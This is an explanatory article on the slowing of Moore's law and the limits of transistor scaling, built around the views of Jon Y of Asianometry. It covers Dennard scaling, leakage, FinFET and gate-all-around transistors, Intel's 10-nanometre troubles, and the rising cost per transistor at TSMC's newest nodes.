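# Jon Y (Asianometry) on the slowing of Moore's Law and the limits of transistor scaling

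## Who Jon Y is, and what has slowed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel three years later, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. His observation became known as Moore's law, and the chip industry used it as a schedule. People in the industry have argued for decades about when it will end. The question now matters for artificial intelligence because the chips that train and run AI models come from the newest and most expensive manufacturing lines. Any slowing there limits how much computing a given amount of money or electricity can provide.

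Jon Y has spent years explaining the chip industry to outsiders. He makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel and newsletter of narrated essays on technology, business and history, mostly Asian. When Stratechery, Ben Thompson's business newsletter, added Asianometry to its subscription bundle in January 2025, the channel had more than 768,000 subscribers and 31 videos on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms. His father designs analog chips, but Jon Y came to the subject indirectly. He told the physicist Steve Hsu that after Berkeley he wrote valuation reports for about three years, worked at Silicon Valley start-ups, and moved to Taipei because the best of his four job offers was there. He told Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors* that the channel began as travel videos for his mother.

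He kept an interest in company histories from his time in finance but lost interest in share prices. He said in ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge* that he starts with the story of a technology and works up from articles to scientific papers to textbooks. He habitually asks who pays for the engineering, and he sees a fab (a chip factory) as "an economic system" as much as a technical one. He told Hsu that a three-nanometre process has some 80 patterned layers at 15 to 20 steps each, or well over a thousand steps in all, though he later told Thompson 700 or 800. So many steps are a business problem because small error rates compound: if each of a thousand steps came out right 99.9 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of the chips would work.

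Several of his videos deal with the shrinking of the transistor. "The 3-D Transistor Transition" covers the FinFET, whose channel stands up like a fin, and "The Gate-All-Around Transistor is Coming" covers its successor. "Why Every 3nm Process Node is Different" explains how one manufacturing generation now splits into many versions, and "AI's Hardware Problem" is about memory. "Why the Chips Get Hot" (2025) traces the heat inside a single transistor. Daniel Nenni posted its script under the same title on the industry forum SemiWiki. Jon Y explains far more than he forecasts, so others mostly have to infer what his account implies for the growth of AI.

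### A switch and three trends

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current enters at the source, flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, and leaves at the drain. The gate, a metal electrode, sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulating oxide. When the voltage on the gate reaches a level called the threshold voltage, its electric field lets charge flow through the channel. Below that level the switch is off or nearly off, and the small current that can still flow matters a great deal.

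For decades, making this switch smaller brought three benefits at once. More transistors fitted on each square millimetre (density). Each transistor switched faster without the chip running hotter (speed at constant power). And each transistor got cheaper, because the price of a wafer (the silicon disc on which a fab makes many chips) rose more slowly than the number of working transistors on it.

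People use "Moore's law" for all of these. In the 1965 passage that opens Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore’s Law*, Moore wrote of "the complexity for minimum component costs", which combines count and cost but doesn't mention speed. TechInsights' *Moore’s Law broken?* notes that the most cited version is about transistors per chip, although Moore later thought density per area and cost more important. In September 2022 Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared Moore's law dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then running Intel, declared it "alive and well". The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* suggests that imprecision is at the root of such disagreements, and that seems right. Huang sells processors by their speed per dollar and Gelsinger was trying to print smaller transistors, so they could judge the same chip differently.

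### Why shrinking once made chips faster for free

Speed was the first of the three to stall. The rule that had tied speed to transistor size comes from a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer, and takes only a few lines to derive.

Every time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance C, made up of gates and wires. Charging it to a voltage V and emptying it again turns an energy of CV² into heat, half on the way up and half on the way down, as a University of Notre Dame lecture on chip design sets out. If this happens f times a second, the power is CV²f. (Most transistors sit idle in most clock cycles, which multiplies the result by some fraction, but shrinking does not change the fraction.)

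Now divide every length by k, including the thickness of the oxide, and divide the voltage by k as well. Capacitance goes as area over thickness, so it falls by k. Voltage squared falls by k². The charge that has to move, C times V, therefore falls by k², while the current that moves it falls only by k, so the switch completes its work k times sooner and the clock can run k times faster. Multiply the three terms:

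power per transistor → (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

The same area now has room for k² times as many transistors, each giving off 1/k² of the heat, so the heat per area doesn't change. With k = 1.4, one generation of shrinking doubles the number of transistors and raises the clock speed by 40 per cent without needing better cooling. Roddy Urquhart of the processor firm Codasip gives the same 40 per cent as the historical gain per generation in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*.

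All of this depends on the voltage coming down. The table shows what happens when it does not.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | Voltage fixed, clock frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per area | k² | k² | k² |
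| Heat per area | 1 | k² | k |
| Heat per area at k = 1.4 | unchanged | about 2 times | 1.4 times |

If the voltage stays fixed while the clock speed keeps rising, heat per area roughly doubles with each generation and is up more than sevenfold after three, which no heat sink can keep up with. The last column shows a less familiar problem that is in some ways worse. Even if designers stop raising the clock speed, heat per area still rises 40 per cent with each generation, unless part of the chip sits idle or the voltage drops a little.

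### Why the voltage stopped falling

The obstacle is the current that still flows when a transistor is "nearly off". Below the threshold voltage, this current falls exponentially but never stops, because a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over the barrier that the gate puts up. At room temperature, even a perfect transistor needs about 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold cut in current, and real ones need more. With a threshold of 300 millivolts, a perfect transistor's current therefore falls by a factor of 100,000 between on and off. Each 60 millivolts taken off the threshold raises its leakage tenfold. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking the transistor does not lower it.

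A designer could lower only the supply voltage and leave the threshold alone, but the current that drives the next switch depends on the gap between the two, so narrowing it slows the chip. Lowering the threshold as well would restore the speed but bring back the leakage. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical floor for the supply at around one volt and adds a second limit, which is that the oxide leaks badly once it is less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers got round the oxide problem with a new hafnium-based insulator, and transistors kept shrinking, but the threshold problem remained.

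In *Why the Chips Get Hot*, Jon Y compares leakage to a tap that still drips after someone has shut it. He explains that a hotter transistor leaks more, and the extra leakage makes more heat. If the cooling cannot break this cycle, the chip destroys itself, which engineers call thermal runaway. The danger was real in the mid-2000s. AnandTech's *Containing the epidemic problems* estimated that a Pentium 4 made on the 45-nanometre process would, without countermeasures, have used 100 to 150 watts on leakage alone.

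### More cores in place of faster ones

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, ran at up to 740 kilohertz and gave off half a watt, according to *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. By late 2002 Intel was demonstrating a Pentium 4 at 4.7 gigahertz, more than six thousand times as fast, and talking of taking the design to "the 10 GHz space". AnandTech contrasted those claims with an Intel presentation from early 2004 that announced an era of multi-core processors. Because of heat, Intel cancelled a successor meant to run at 5 to 7 gigahertz. University of North Dakota's *The Power Wall* plots clock rate and power over nine generations of Intel chips. The two climb together for decades, then flatten together at the limit of what ordinary cooling can carry away. The fastest desktop processors now run at around 6 gigahertz, but would have passed 250 if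 clock rates had kept rising 40 per cent every two years since the 2002 demonstration.

Jon Y describes this as a software problem as well as a hardware one. In Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 2023 conversation with Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, he said that Intel could no longer raise the clock speed, so it split the processor into cores that work independently on pieces of a task. This was a serious nuisance for the Windows PC world. Programs that had sped up every year without any changes now had to be rewritten to use several cores, and not every program can use them. If a tenth of a job must run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores cannot finish the job more than ten times faster. Because of this limit, known as Amdahl's law, a faster core was more useful to most programmers than a second one.

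The limit barely affects graphics, since each patch of the screen can be computed without waiting for the others. Graphics processors, or GPUs, could therefore take the idea much further than Intel's processors did. Jon Y contrasts the 16, 20 or perhaps 50 cores of a central processor with the thousands in a GPU. Neural networks turned out to have the same structure, since they consist mostly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. He doubts that anyone foresaw this. The failure of Dennard scaling therefore hurt AI less than it hurt almost any other kind of software, because AI can use more transistors even when they are no faster.

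It still has to pay for the power. Shrinking a transistor does lower its capacitance, and new designs save energy in other ways, so The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025) goes too far in saying that shrinking has not significantly improved energy efficiency since the mid-2000s. TSMC's newest generation in mass production, N2, offers 15 per cent more speed or 30 per cent less power than the one before it, but a chip designer can't get both in full. Under Dennard's rule, a designer got 40 per cent more speed from each transistor and halved its power in the same step.

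### Node names and the density record

Density is harder to follow than clock speed, partly because the industry's labels obscure it. Each generation of manufacturing, or node, carries a number that sounds like a length: 28 nanometres, 5 nanometres, N2. Jon Y calls it "a marketing term". He told Moorhouse and Righetti that it used to describe distances on the chip, until manufacturers turned the transistor on its side to make the FinFET. Improvements then came from how the transistor worked, not only from how many fitted, so the old measure stopped making sense, but the companies kept counting down. TechInsights' *FinFET Transistor Evolution* places the move to FinFETs at Intel's 22-nanometre node and at the contract manufacturers' 16-nanometre nodes. According to The Shape of Code, node names stopped matching sizes in about 2014.

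The density figures Thompson collected for TSMC show that node names overstate the gains in density. If the names were lengths, density would have risen 31-fold from 28 to 5 nanometres, but it rose about eightfold. The discrepancy began before the FinFET. From 90 to 28 nanometres, density should have risen tenfold, but it rose fivefold. The FinFET ended a naming convention that was already unreliable, and the only safe approach now is to ignore the names and count transistors.

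| TSMC nodes | Years | Million transistors per mm² | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm to 28 nm | 2004 to 2011 | 3.4 to 16.6 | 3.1 years |
| 28 nm to 5 nm | 2011 to 2020 | 16.6 to 138.2 | 2.9 years |
| 5 nm to N3E | 2020 to 2023 | 138.2 to 215.6 | 4.7 years |

Thompson cautions that his older figures are only roughly right, but the first two rows don't match his text. He writes that Moore's two-year doubling held until the last decade or so and then slipped to three years. At TSMC, the doubling took about three years throughout, and it was no slower in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Dennard scaling failed near the start of this record, but density kept rising at its old pace for some fifteen years after speed stalled.

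TSMC, however, spent part of that time catching up. Jon Y told Thompson that Intel was arguably two generations ahead just before its troubles at 14 nanometres. A company that is catching up can keep a steady pace while the leading edge slows, so the industry's slowdown may have begun somewhat earlier than TSMC's record suggests.

There is little doubt that density has grown more slowly since 2020. At the pace of the step to N3E, the better of TSMC's first two three-nanometre versions, density would take nearly five years to double. When TSMC unveiled the next node, N2, Shilov (2022) wrote in *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* that its gains in speed and density were "considerably less tangible" than its savings in power. TechInsights reports in *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* that N2 is now in high-volume production, and TSMC puts its density at a little over 1.15 times that of N3E. The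 two nodes are about two years apart, so at that rate density would double about once a decade. The comparison with older nodes probably overstates the slowdown a little, since TSMC quotes the 1.15 for a chip that mixes logic with memory and analog circuits, which shrink less readily, while the older figures appear to describe dense logic alone.

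## The case that redesigned transistors can keep scaling going

When Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti asked Jon Y on Hear This Idea in 2023 whether hardware would stop AI training runs from growing, he talked mostly about money. He said Moore's law is "not fundamentally limited right now by physics in some ways", and that if customers keep paying, TSMC, Samsung and Intel will "move heaven and earth" for another 10 to 20 years. The last fifteen years support this hedged engineering claim fairly well. Chipmakers have twice reached a size at which their transistors no longer turned off properly, and both times they got past it by changing the transistor's shape.

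### Why a short transistor leaks

A transistor is off when the gate maintains an energy barrier between the source and drain. The source and drain also have electric fields, which extend slightly into the channel from each end. These fields hardly matter in a long channel, but they cover much of a short one, so the gate loses control of the channel.

As All About Circuits' *Nanoscale SCE* explains, these fields then account for part of the charge under the gate, so less gate voltage opens the channel and the threshold falls. The voltage on the drain also pulls the barrier down from the far end. Charge slips across deep in the silicon, where the gate's field is weakest. Engineers call all of this short-channel effects, and the harm grows quickly because leakage depends exponentially on two quantities at once:

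leakage ∝ 10^(−V_t / S), where S ≈ 60 mV × (1 + C_dep / C_ox)

V_t is the threshold voltage, and S is the reduction in gate voltage that cuts the current tenfold. C_ox measures how strongly the gate acts on the channel through the oxide, and C_dep measures how strongly the silicon underneath acts on it. In a short channel, the drain's influence raises S further. If shortening the channel lowers the threshold from 300 to 200 millivolts and raises S from the ideal 60 millivolts to 100 millivolts, leakage grows a thousandfold, from 1/100,000 of the current at threshold to 1/100.

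Engineers held this off for years by changing the flat, or planar, transistor. They added more impurity atoms (dopants) to the channel, which confined the fields of the source and drain to the ends, but the extra atoms also scattered the charge and slowed it. They made the source and drain shallower to close off the deep path, which raised their electrical resistance. They thinned the oxide until charge began to tunnel through it. SHMJ, Japan's museum of semiconductor history, credits two later inventions with easing these side effects: strained silicon, a stretched crystal in which charge moves faster, and the hafnium-based, or high-k, insulators of 2007, which let the gate act strongly through a thicker layer. According to James in *Gate-All-Around Cranks Up Logic Speed*, such fixes carried planar transistors as far as the 28-nanometre node. None of them removed the silicon beneath the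 channel, where the drain's field caused the problem.

In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), Chenming Hu of Berkeley, who co-invented the FinFET, compares turning off a transistor to stopping the water in a garden hose on a soggy lawn. Ten pairs of hands can shut off a long hose. If the hose is so short that only one finger fits on it, pressing down doesn't work, because the lawn gives way. Chipmakers had coped partly by keeping the voltage up. At 45 nanometres they used 0.9 volts instead of the 0.45 the old trend called for, which takes four times the power.

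### The FinFET

Hu's solution was the FinFET, in which the gate covers the top and both sides of an upright silicon fin. No part of the fin is far from the gate, and there is little spare silicon for charge to leak through, so C_dep almost vanishes and S falls back towards 60 mV per decade.

Researchers at Hitachi had demonstrated the concept in 1989, according to IEEE's *FinFETs*, and Hu's group made it manufacturable. In 1996 DARPA, the American defence research agency, asked for proposals for transistors smaller than 25 nanometres, when the industry was making 250-nanometre ones and most people expected trouble below 100. Hu submitted a proposal, and his group published its results in 1999. Within months Intel invited him in, and he guessed that production was ten years off. Intel announced its 22-nanometre FinFETs in 2011 and said they would halve power consumption. SemiWiki's *FinFET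 Wiki* dates TSMC's first FinFETs to 2014 and Samsung's to 2015.

Fins limit designers to fixed steps in current. A transistor's current depends on the width of its channel, which is the distance around the silicon that the gate touches. TechInsights' *FinFET Transistors* gives this width for a fin as twice its height plus its thickness, so a fin 50 nanometres tall and 6 thick has a width of 106 nanometres. A designer who needs more current can add a second fin to get 212 nanometres, or a third to get 318, but cannot choose a width in between, because the wiring layers above leave little room for fins of different heights.

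Shrinking made this worse. Designers assemble logic from ready-made blocks called standard cells, which got smaller partly by losing fins, going from three per transistor to two and then one, according to imec, a chip research centre in Belgium. Manufacturers made each fin taller and thinner to make up for the lost current until, as James notes, it was no longer mechanically stable. Some current also leaks through the bottom of the fin, which still joins the silicon below.

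### A gate on every side

The obvious remedy was to wrap the gate round the fourth side. Researchers built a silicon transistor like that in 1990, so the idea is about as old as the FinFET. The early versions used thin wires for the channel. A wire's thinness keeps all its charge close to the gate, which makes it easy to shut off, but also limits the current it carries when on. Ye, Ernst and Khare (2019) recount in *The Last Silicon Transistor* how Ernst's colleagues at CEA-Leti in France replaced the wires in 2006 with a stack of thin, flat sheets. In 2017 Khare's group at IBM showed that stacked sheets gave more channel width than a FinFET on the same area of chip.

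Making them is awkward. Most chipmaking tools cut straight down or fill straight up, and this design needs empty space underneath things. The fab gets it by building in layers that it later dissolves:

1. It grows alternate crystal layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer. The silicon will be the channel. The silicon-germanium only holds the silicon layers apart.
2. It cuts the stack into tall, narrow fins and fills the trenches between them with insulator. Oxidation can deform the sheets at this stage, so imec added a protective liner and lowered the heat.
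3. It lays a temporary gate across each fin and cuts away the stack on either side. Then it etches the exposed ends of the silicon-germanium sideways and fills the notches with insulator. These "inner spacers" will separate the real gate from the source and drain, and imec considers them the most complex part of the process.
4. It grows the source and drain at the two ends and removes the temporary gate.
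5. It etches out the silicon-germanium with a chemical that barely touches silicon. The silicon sheets now hang between source and drain like bridges, and the fab has to stop them sticking to each other.
6. It coats the sheets with insulator and then with gate metal. It uses gases that settle on every exposed surface, including the undersides, and build up the coating one atomic layer at a time.

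The pattern in the second step sets the width of a sheet, so a designer can choose it. IBM made stacks of three sheets, with widths from 8 to 50 nanometres. If each sheet is 5 nanometres thick, the channel width of a stack can be anything from 78 to 330 nanometres, whereas the fins above offered 106, 212 or 318. Designers can use wide sheets in the parts of a chip that must be fast and narrow ones elsewhere to save power.

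Much of the rest carries over from the FinFET, so Jon Y, in his Asianometry video, describes the new transistor as an evolution that favours manufacturers with long experience of making fins. Planar transistors were the industry's leading type for about fifty years and FinFETs for a little over ten, and he does not say how long their successor will last.

### What N2 gained, and who can make it

N2, TSMC's first gate-all-around node, offers 15 per cent more speed or 30 per cent less power, and 1.15 times the density. TrendForce's *TSMC Reveals N2 Nanosheet Details* (2024) puts the power saving at up to 35 per cent. Not all of the improvement comes from the new transistor. Koch and Patel's *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* (2025), a report from the industry's main device conference, describes new tungsten contacts to the gate that made a test circuit more than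 6 per cent faster, and a new way of printing one of the lowest wiring layers that halved that layer's capacitance.

The redesign fixed the leakage, but density rose only modestly because the gate is only part of what a transistor occupies. In the laboratory, Intel has made a gate-all-around transistor with a gate only 6 nanometres long, though engineers had thought silicon impractical below about 10. Koch and Patel report that the device turns off almost as sharply as theory allows, although its drain still interferes about twice as much as in N2. This is the best single piece of evidence for Jon Y's remark about physics. But on today's densest chips, there is a gate roughly every 50 nanometres, and contacts and spacers fill most of that distance, so cutting a 15-nanometre gate to 6 would save less than a fifth of it. Changing the transistor's shape also cannot get S below 60 millivolts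 at room temperature, so gate-all-around does not bring back Dennard scaling.

TSMC began volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* (Liang and Hsiao). *TSMC 2Q26 profit surges 77% to a record on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports the first revenue from N2 in the second quarter of 2026. By July, one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month, according to *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026). In September, *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (Le Comptoir du Hardware, 2026) gave a company-wide target of 120,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, a fifth more than the previous goal.

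Samsung was the first to mass-produce gate-all-around transistors, but it made few products with them at first. SemiWiki dates mass production to June 2022, and TechInsights' *Samsung 3nm GAA Process* found the transistors inside a cryptocurrency-mining machine. The research firm SemiAnalysis was unimpressed. Its *Clash of the Foundries* notes that in its early years the process made only a low-volume bitcoin chip and a watch chip of under 20 square millimetres. Small chips are easier to make because a stray defect spoils little silicon. The bitcoin chip also had no SRAM, the on-chip memory that uses some of the smallest transistors and is a hard test of any new process.

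Intel's version is 18A, which also delivers power in a new way. Jon Y told Stratechery in January 2025 that it looked good "on a conceptual level", but that Intel has a history of introducing concepts nobody else adopts. A year later, Liang and Hsiao reported that Intel and Samsung were both making progress, but that because of their yields, TSMC was the only company supplying this generation to outside customers.

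### What comes after the nanosheet

The first of several further changes is backside power, which moves the wires that deliver power underneath the transistors. On most chips, these wires take up a lot of room in the same layers as the signal wires. To move them, the fab bonds two wafers together and thins one of them almost to nothing. Jon Y calls wafer bonding a relatively young technology, and he agreed with Thompson that a fault at this stage is expensive because so much finished work has to be thrown away. Intel builds backside power into 18A, while TSMC left it out of N2 and plans it for A16, a later node.

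The signal wires need work too. Chipmakers moved from aluminium to copper when aluminium's resistance began to delay signals. Copper seeps into silicon, so each copper wire needs a lining, and in a very narrow wire the lining takes up space needed for the copper. Jon Y expects ruthenium to be the next big change. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* shows that replacement metals were still a research topic at the end of 2025.

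Stacking transistors offers the largest gain. Logic circuits use transistors in pairs, in which one turns off when the other turns on. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel’s Stacked Nanosheet Transistors Could Be the Next Step in Moore’s Law* explains that the two have sat side by side for decades. A complementary FET, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. Koch and Patel estimate that this increases density by about 1.5 times, roughly as much as three steps the size of N2 would.

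It is also much harder to build than a nanosheet. One route is to make both transistors in a single very tall stack. The other is to finish the lower one, bond fresh silicon over it and build the upper one there. imec warns that the fab must then keep the upper layer's processing near 500°C to protect what is beneath, although some of the usual steps need about 900°C. TSMC has made a working pair wired together as a basic logic gate, which Koch and Patel consider a step ahead of its rivals. SemiAnalysis expects every leading-edge node to stay with gate-all-around until the end of the decade, so production is some way off. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* that TSMC's next full node, A14, is due in volume in 2028.

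### How Intel lost its lead at 10 nanometres

Even if each invention is promising, a company may not be able to put them all into one factory on time. Jon Y's cautionary example is Intel, which he says was "really killing it" in 2011. It developed its 14- and 10-nanometre nodes in parallel, and he recalls an investor slide that promised to double density at 14 nanometres and double it again at 10. He told Stratechery that this "simply was too much".

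The finest patterns needed EUV, lithography that uses extreme ultraviolet light. In 2012 and 2013 its light source was far too weak for production. Intel went ahead with older machines. According to SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death*, it tried to introduce quadruple patterning, cobalt wiring and a contact placed directly over the working part of the gate all at once. Quadruple patterning uses repeated steps to make lines far finer than the machine can print in one go. Yields were bad. Jon Y says his friend Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis insists that cobalt was to blame, but Jon Y thinks that outsiders don't really know and that the whole specification was overambitious.

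The delay to Intel's 10-nanometre process was a worse problem because Intel also designs its own chips. Its product teams had already designed for a process that the factories could not deliver, and they had to redo those designs, which Jon Y says took two years. SemiAnalysis estimates that fixing the process itself took three years.

Other companies went on to make much denser chips, so the laws of physics allowed further scaling. Intel had trouble because it needed so many unproven techniques at the same time. Suppose each of four new techniques has an 80 per cent chance of being ready on schedule. If a node needs all four and the chances are independent, it has about a 41 per cent chance of being on time.

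TSMC makes smaller changes from one node to the next. Jon Y says it builds each node on earlier ones that worked, with engineers adding a step, testing it and removing it if it fails. TSMC brought out its own, less ambitious 10-nanometre process on schedule in 2016. But this method doesn't prevent every delay. In *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, Gwennap expected TSMC's 3-nanometre chips to arrive three years after its 5-nanometre ones, instead of the usual two, and to bring a smaller gain in density than earlier nodes had.

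Thompson asked whether a company that works like this can get the industry past a barrier as big as the one the FinFET overcame. Jon Y called it one of the big questions and said people inside TSMC are aware of it. He said Intel supplied the "moonshot thinking", and he doesn't think TSMC has the culture for it. The working CFET gate is slight evidence against his view, though a laboratory demonstration doesn't commit a company to a production date. The history of earlier transistors supports him more. Berkeley developed the FinFET with defence money, and Intel was the first to risk manufacturing it. French and American laboratories developed the nanosheet, and Samsung manufactured it three years before TSMC did. TSMC has been very good at following, but it may have nobody to follow if Intel and Samsung cannot afford to go first.

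## The case that cost will end scaling before physics does

In October 2024 Jon Y told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that N2 makes no economic sense. He called it "a monstrosity" that "should not exist" without the concentrated spending of "like five players". He was half joking, but the underlying argument is his most distinctive view on the future of Moore's law.

After TSMC began making chips for other companies, imitators opened in Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan. Each new node then became harder to make and cost more than the last. Manufacturers had to pool orders from more customers to pay for each node and put the profit into the next, and those that couldn't get enough orders dropped out. If costs keep rising, even the last manufacturer left, with every willing customer in the world, may one day be unable to raise the money for another node. Jon Y expects that eventually "the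 next node will not be possible at all" on economic grounds, though he was speaking of N2 "as a concept" and did not say that N2 was that point.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the third person in the conversation, was the main source of the idea that AI rescued the newest nodes. He saw a strong argument that the next node would not have been viable without AI. When Dwarkesh Patel asked what "viable" meant, Jon Y said it meant money. Dylan Patel pointed out that Apple moved only half of its iPhone volume to 3-nanometre chips when they arrived. Even the richest customer seemed to have less and less reason to pay for a new node. Among TSMC's rivals, Samsung was funding its nodes with money from memory chips, and Intel with money from its former monopoly in processors. Jon Y added private equity, subsidies, debt and savings from layoffs to the list of funding sources.

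Jon Y told Hear This Idea in 2023 that "the only thing the semiconductor industry wants is money", and he called Moore's law "partly an economic state". Changes such as the move to copper wiring happened because a big customer was willing to pay for them. That customer used to be Intel. By 2023 it was Apple, which he put at around 20 per cent of TSMC's revenue. Huawei had shared the role of first customer for new nodes, but it was no longer available. He was worried about Apple, and people at TSMC feared it would one day look at its chips and decide "we're good". He said he would raise an eyebrow if an AI company became the exclusive launch customer for a node.

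The cost argument compares how fast the capital needed for each node grows with how fast leading-edge revenue grows, so it doesn't give a date for the end of scaling. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), an analysis from the research firm Creative Strategies, estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month took about $16 billion of capital at N5 and takes $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16, an increase of roughly 35 per cent per node. If leading-edge revenue grows 20 per cent a year, manufacturers can afford such an increase every 20 months without spending a larger share of that revenue. At 10 per cent growth they can afford one about every three years, and at 5 per cent, about every six. A shortage of money would therefore probably show up first as longer gaps between nodes, and there might never be an obvious last node.

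### Why each node costs more

Jon Y told Hsu that a 3-nanometre process takes over a thousand steps but told Stratechery it takes 700 or 800, perhaps because he was counting steps differently. For the economics, the total matters less than the increase from one process to the next, and he has heard that N2 takes about 20 per cent more steps than N3. N2 fits about 15 per cent more transistors into the same area, so even if each step costs the same, each transistor costs about 4 per cent more.

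More steps also mean more chances to ruin a chip. Taking 750 steps for N3 and 900 for N2, the share of chips that survive them all is:

| Success rate of each step | 750 steps | 900 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 per cent | 47 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 93 per cent | 91 per cent |

The extra 150 steps destroy one working chip in seven at the lower success rate, but hardly any at the higher one. (Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that a thousand steps at 98 or 99 per cent would still leave 40 per cent of the chips working, which was a slip. At 99 per cent, about one chip in 23,000 would work.) The table treats all steps as equally risky and independent, but real steps are neither. Jon Y believes that problems come mostly from newly introduced steps, or from steps that interact badly. A node with 150 new steps is therefore likely to start with worse yields than the table implies, and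 the manufacturer pays for the ruined wafers while it learns to improve them.

The machines have become more expensive too. An EUV scanner costs around $200 million and a leading-edge fab $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Jon Y told Stratechery that fabs keep the expense down by using EUV for only a small share of the steps and older lithography for the rest. Fabs also used to carry over much of their equipment from one node to the next. Bajarin estimates that they could reuse 60 to 70 per cent of it in the last major transition, but thinks that share is now collapsing because gate-all-around transistors and backside power make many of the old tools obsolete.

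Customers also have a fixed cost, since Jon Y says it takes "hundreds of millions of dollars" to develop a chip for an advanced node. Suppose the figure is $500 million. A company that sells 100 million phones pays $5 per phone. A company that sells a million AI accelerators pays $500 for each, which is still small compared with their price. A maker of factory equipment that needs 100,000 chips would pay $5,000 for each, so it stays on an older node. The number of customers for the newest nodes can therefore shrink even while their total spending grows.

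The same arithmetic applies to manufacturers. Jon Y told Hsu that most contract manufacturers, other than TSMC and perhaps Samsung, make no substantial profit because they process too few wafers to cover their capital costs and too few to learn from. He said in Asian Century Stocks' *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry* that "volume in semiconductors is everything". TSMC was then spending $30 billion a year on plant and processing more than ten million wafers.

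### What a transistor costs

The economic form of Moore's law depends on one fraction:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (transistors per mm² × usable area × yield)

Because wafer area stays the same from node to node, transistors at equal yield get cheaper only if density rises by a larger factor than the wafer price. In the classic case described in Chip History's *Moore's Law 101*, density doubles, so a wafer can cost 40 per cent more and each transistor still costs only 0.7 times what it did. According to TechInsights, Moore said in the 1990s that he believed his law would fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30 per cent.

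TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices. Press reports put an N2 wafer at about $30,000. The rumoured price for N3 was $20,000, which SemiAnalysis disputed. Take both numbers at face value, and suppose that densely packed logic fills the wafer to its edge and every transistor works:

N3: $20,000 / 15.2 trillion transistors = $1.32 per billion

N2: $30,000 / 17.5 trillion transistors = $1.71 per billion

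A transistor costs 30 per cent more on N2 than on N3, or 45 per cent more if N3 wafers actually cost $18,000. N2's transistors would be cheaper only if an N3 wafer cost more than about $26,000.

For the step before that, from N5 to N3E, SemiAnalysis reported wafers costing about 35 per cent more, while density in TSMC's record rose 56 per cent. On those numbers, each transistor got 13 per cent cheaper. But Dylan Patel says that logic improved by only about 30 per cent in that step and that SRAM, the on-chip memory, did not shrink at all, which wipes out the saving on a chip with a lot of SRAM.

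This fits a finding by Milind Shah of Google, reported by Tom's Hardware. The cost of a transistor used to fall by about 30% with each generation. Shah found that it has been flat since the 28-nanometre process, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012. TSMC's transistor density rose about eightfold between that process and 5 nanometres, so the cost of a finished wafer must have risen about as much. The economic form of Moore's law therefore seems to have stopped years before density growth slowed, and few people outside the industry noticed, because chips kept improving.

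Bajarin thinks the cost per transistor, after staying flat, is now rising. His model puts a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. These figures are several times those above because big chips waste more space at the edge of the wafer, are more likely to have defects and pack their transistors less tightly than the densest logic. He had to piece together much of the data and puts more weight on the rise than on the exact figures. TechInsights' *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* also reports a rise, because the cost of a wafer per unit of area is growing faster than transistor density.

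### TSMC's cost and TSMC's price

Most of these figures mix up TSMC's manufacturing cost with the chip designer's cost, which is TSMC's price and includes its margin. Bajarin writes of the cost "to manufacture" transistors, but wafer pricing is one of the inputs he varies, so his estimate appears to include the margin too.

His capital figures allow a rough separation. A plant that processes 50,000 wafers a month processes three million in five years, a common period for writing off equipment. Spread over those wafers, the capital comes to about $5,300 each at N5 and between $9,300 and $10,000 at N2. Here are the three comparisons side by side:

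| Step | What rose | By how much | Density | Per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | Wafer price | 35 per cent | up 56 per cent | down 13 per cent |
| N3E to N2 | Wafer price | about 50 per cent | up 15 per cent | up about 30 per cent |
| N5 to N2 | Capital per wafer | 75 to 88 per cent | up 79 per cent | roughly flat |

Capital per transistor has barely changed over two nodes, at least for dense logic. Equipment makes up well over two-thirds of the cost of producing a wafer, according to TechPowerUp, so an N2 wafer probably costs TSMC less than $15,000 to make in a plant running at full capacity. At a price of $30,000, half or more would be margin. Some of that margin pays for research on later nodes, and some probably reflects weak competition from Samsung and Intel.

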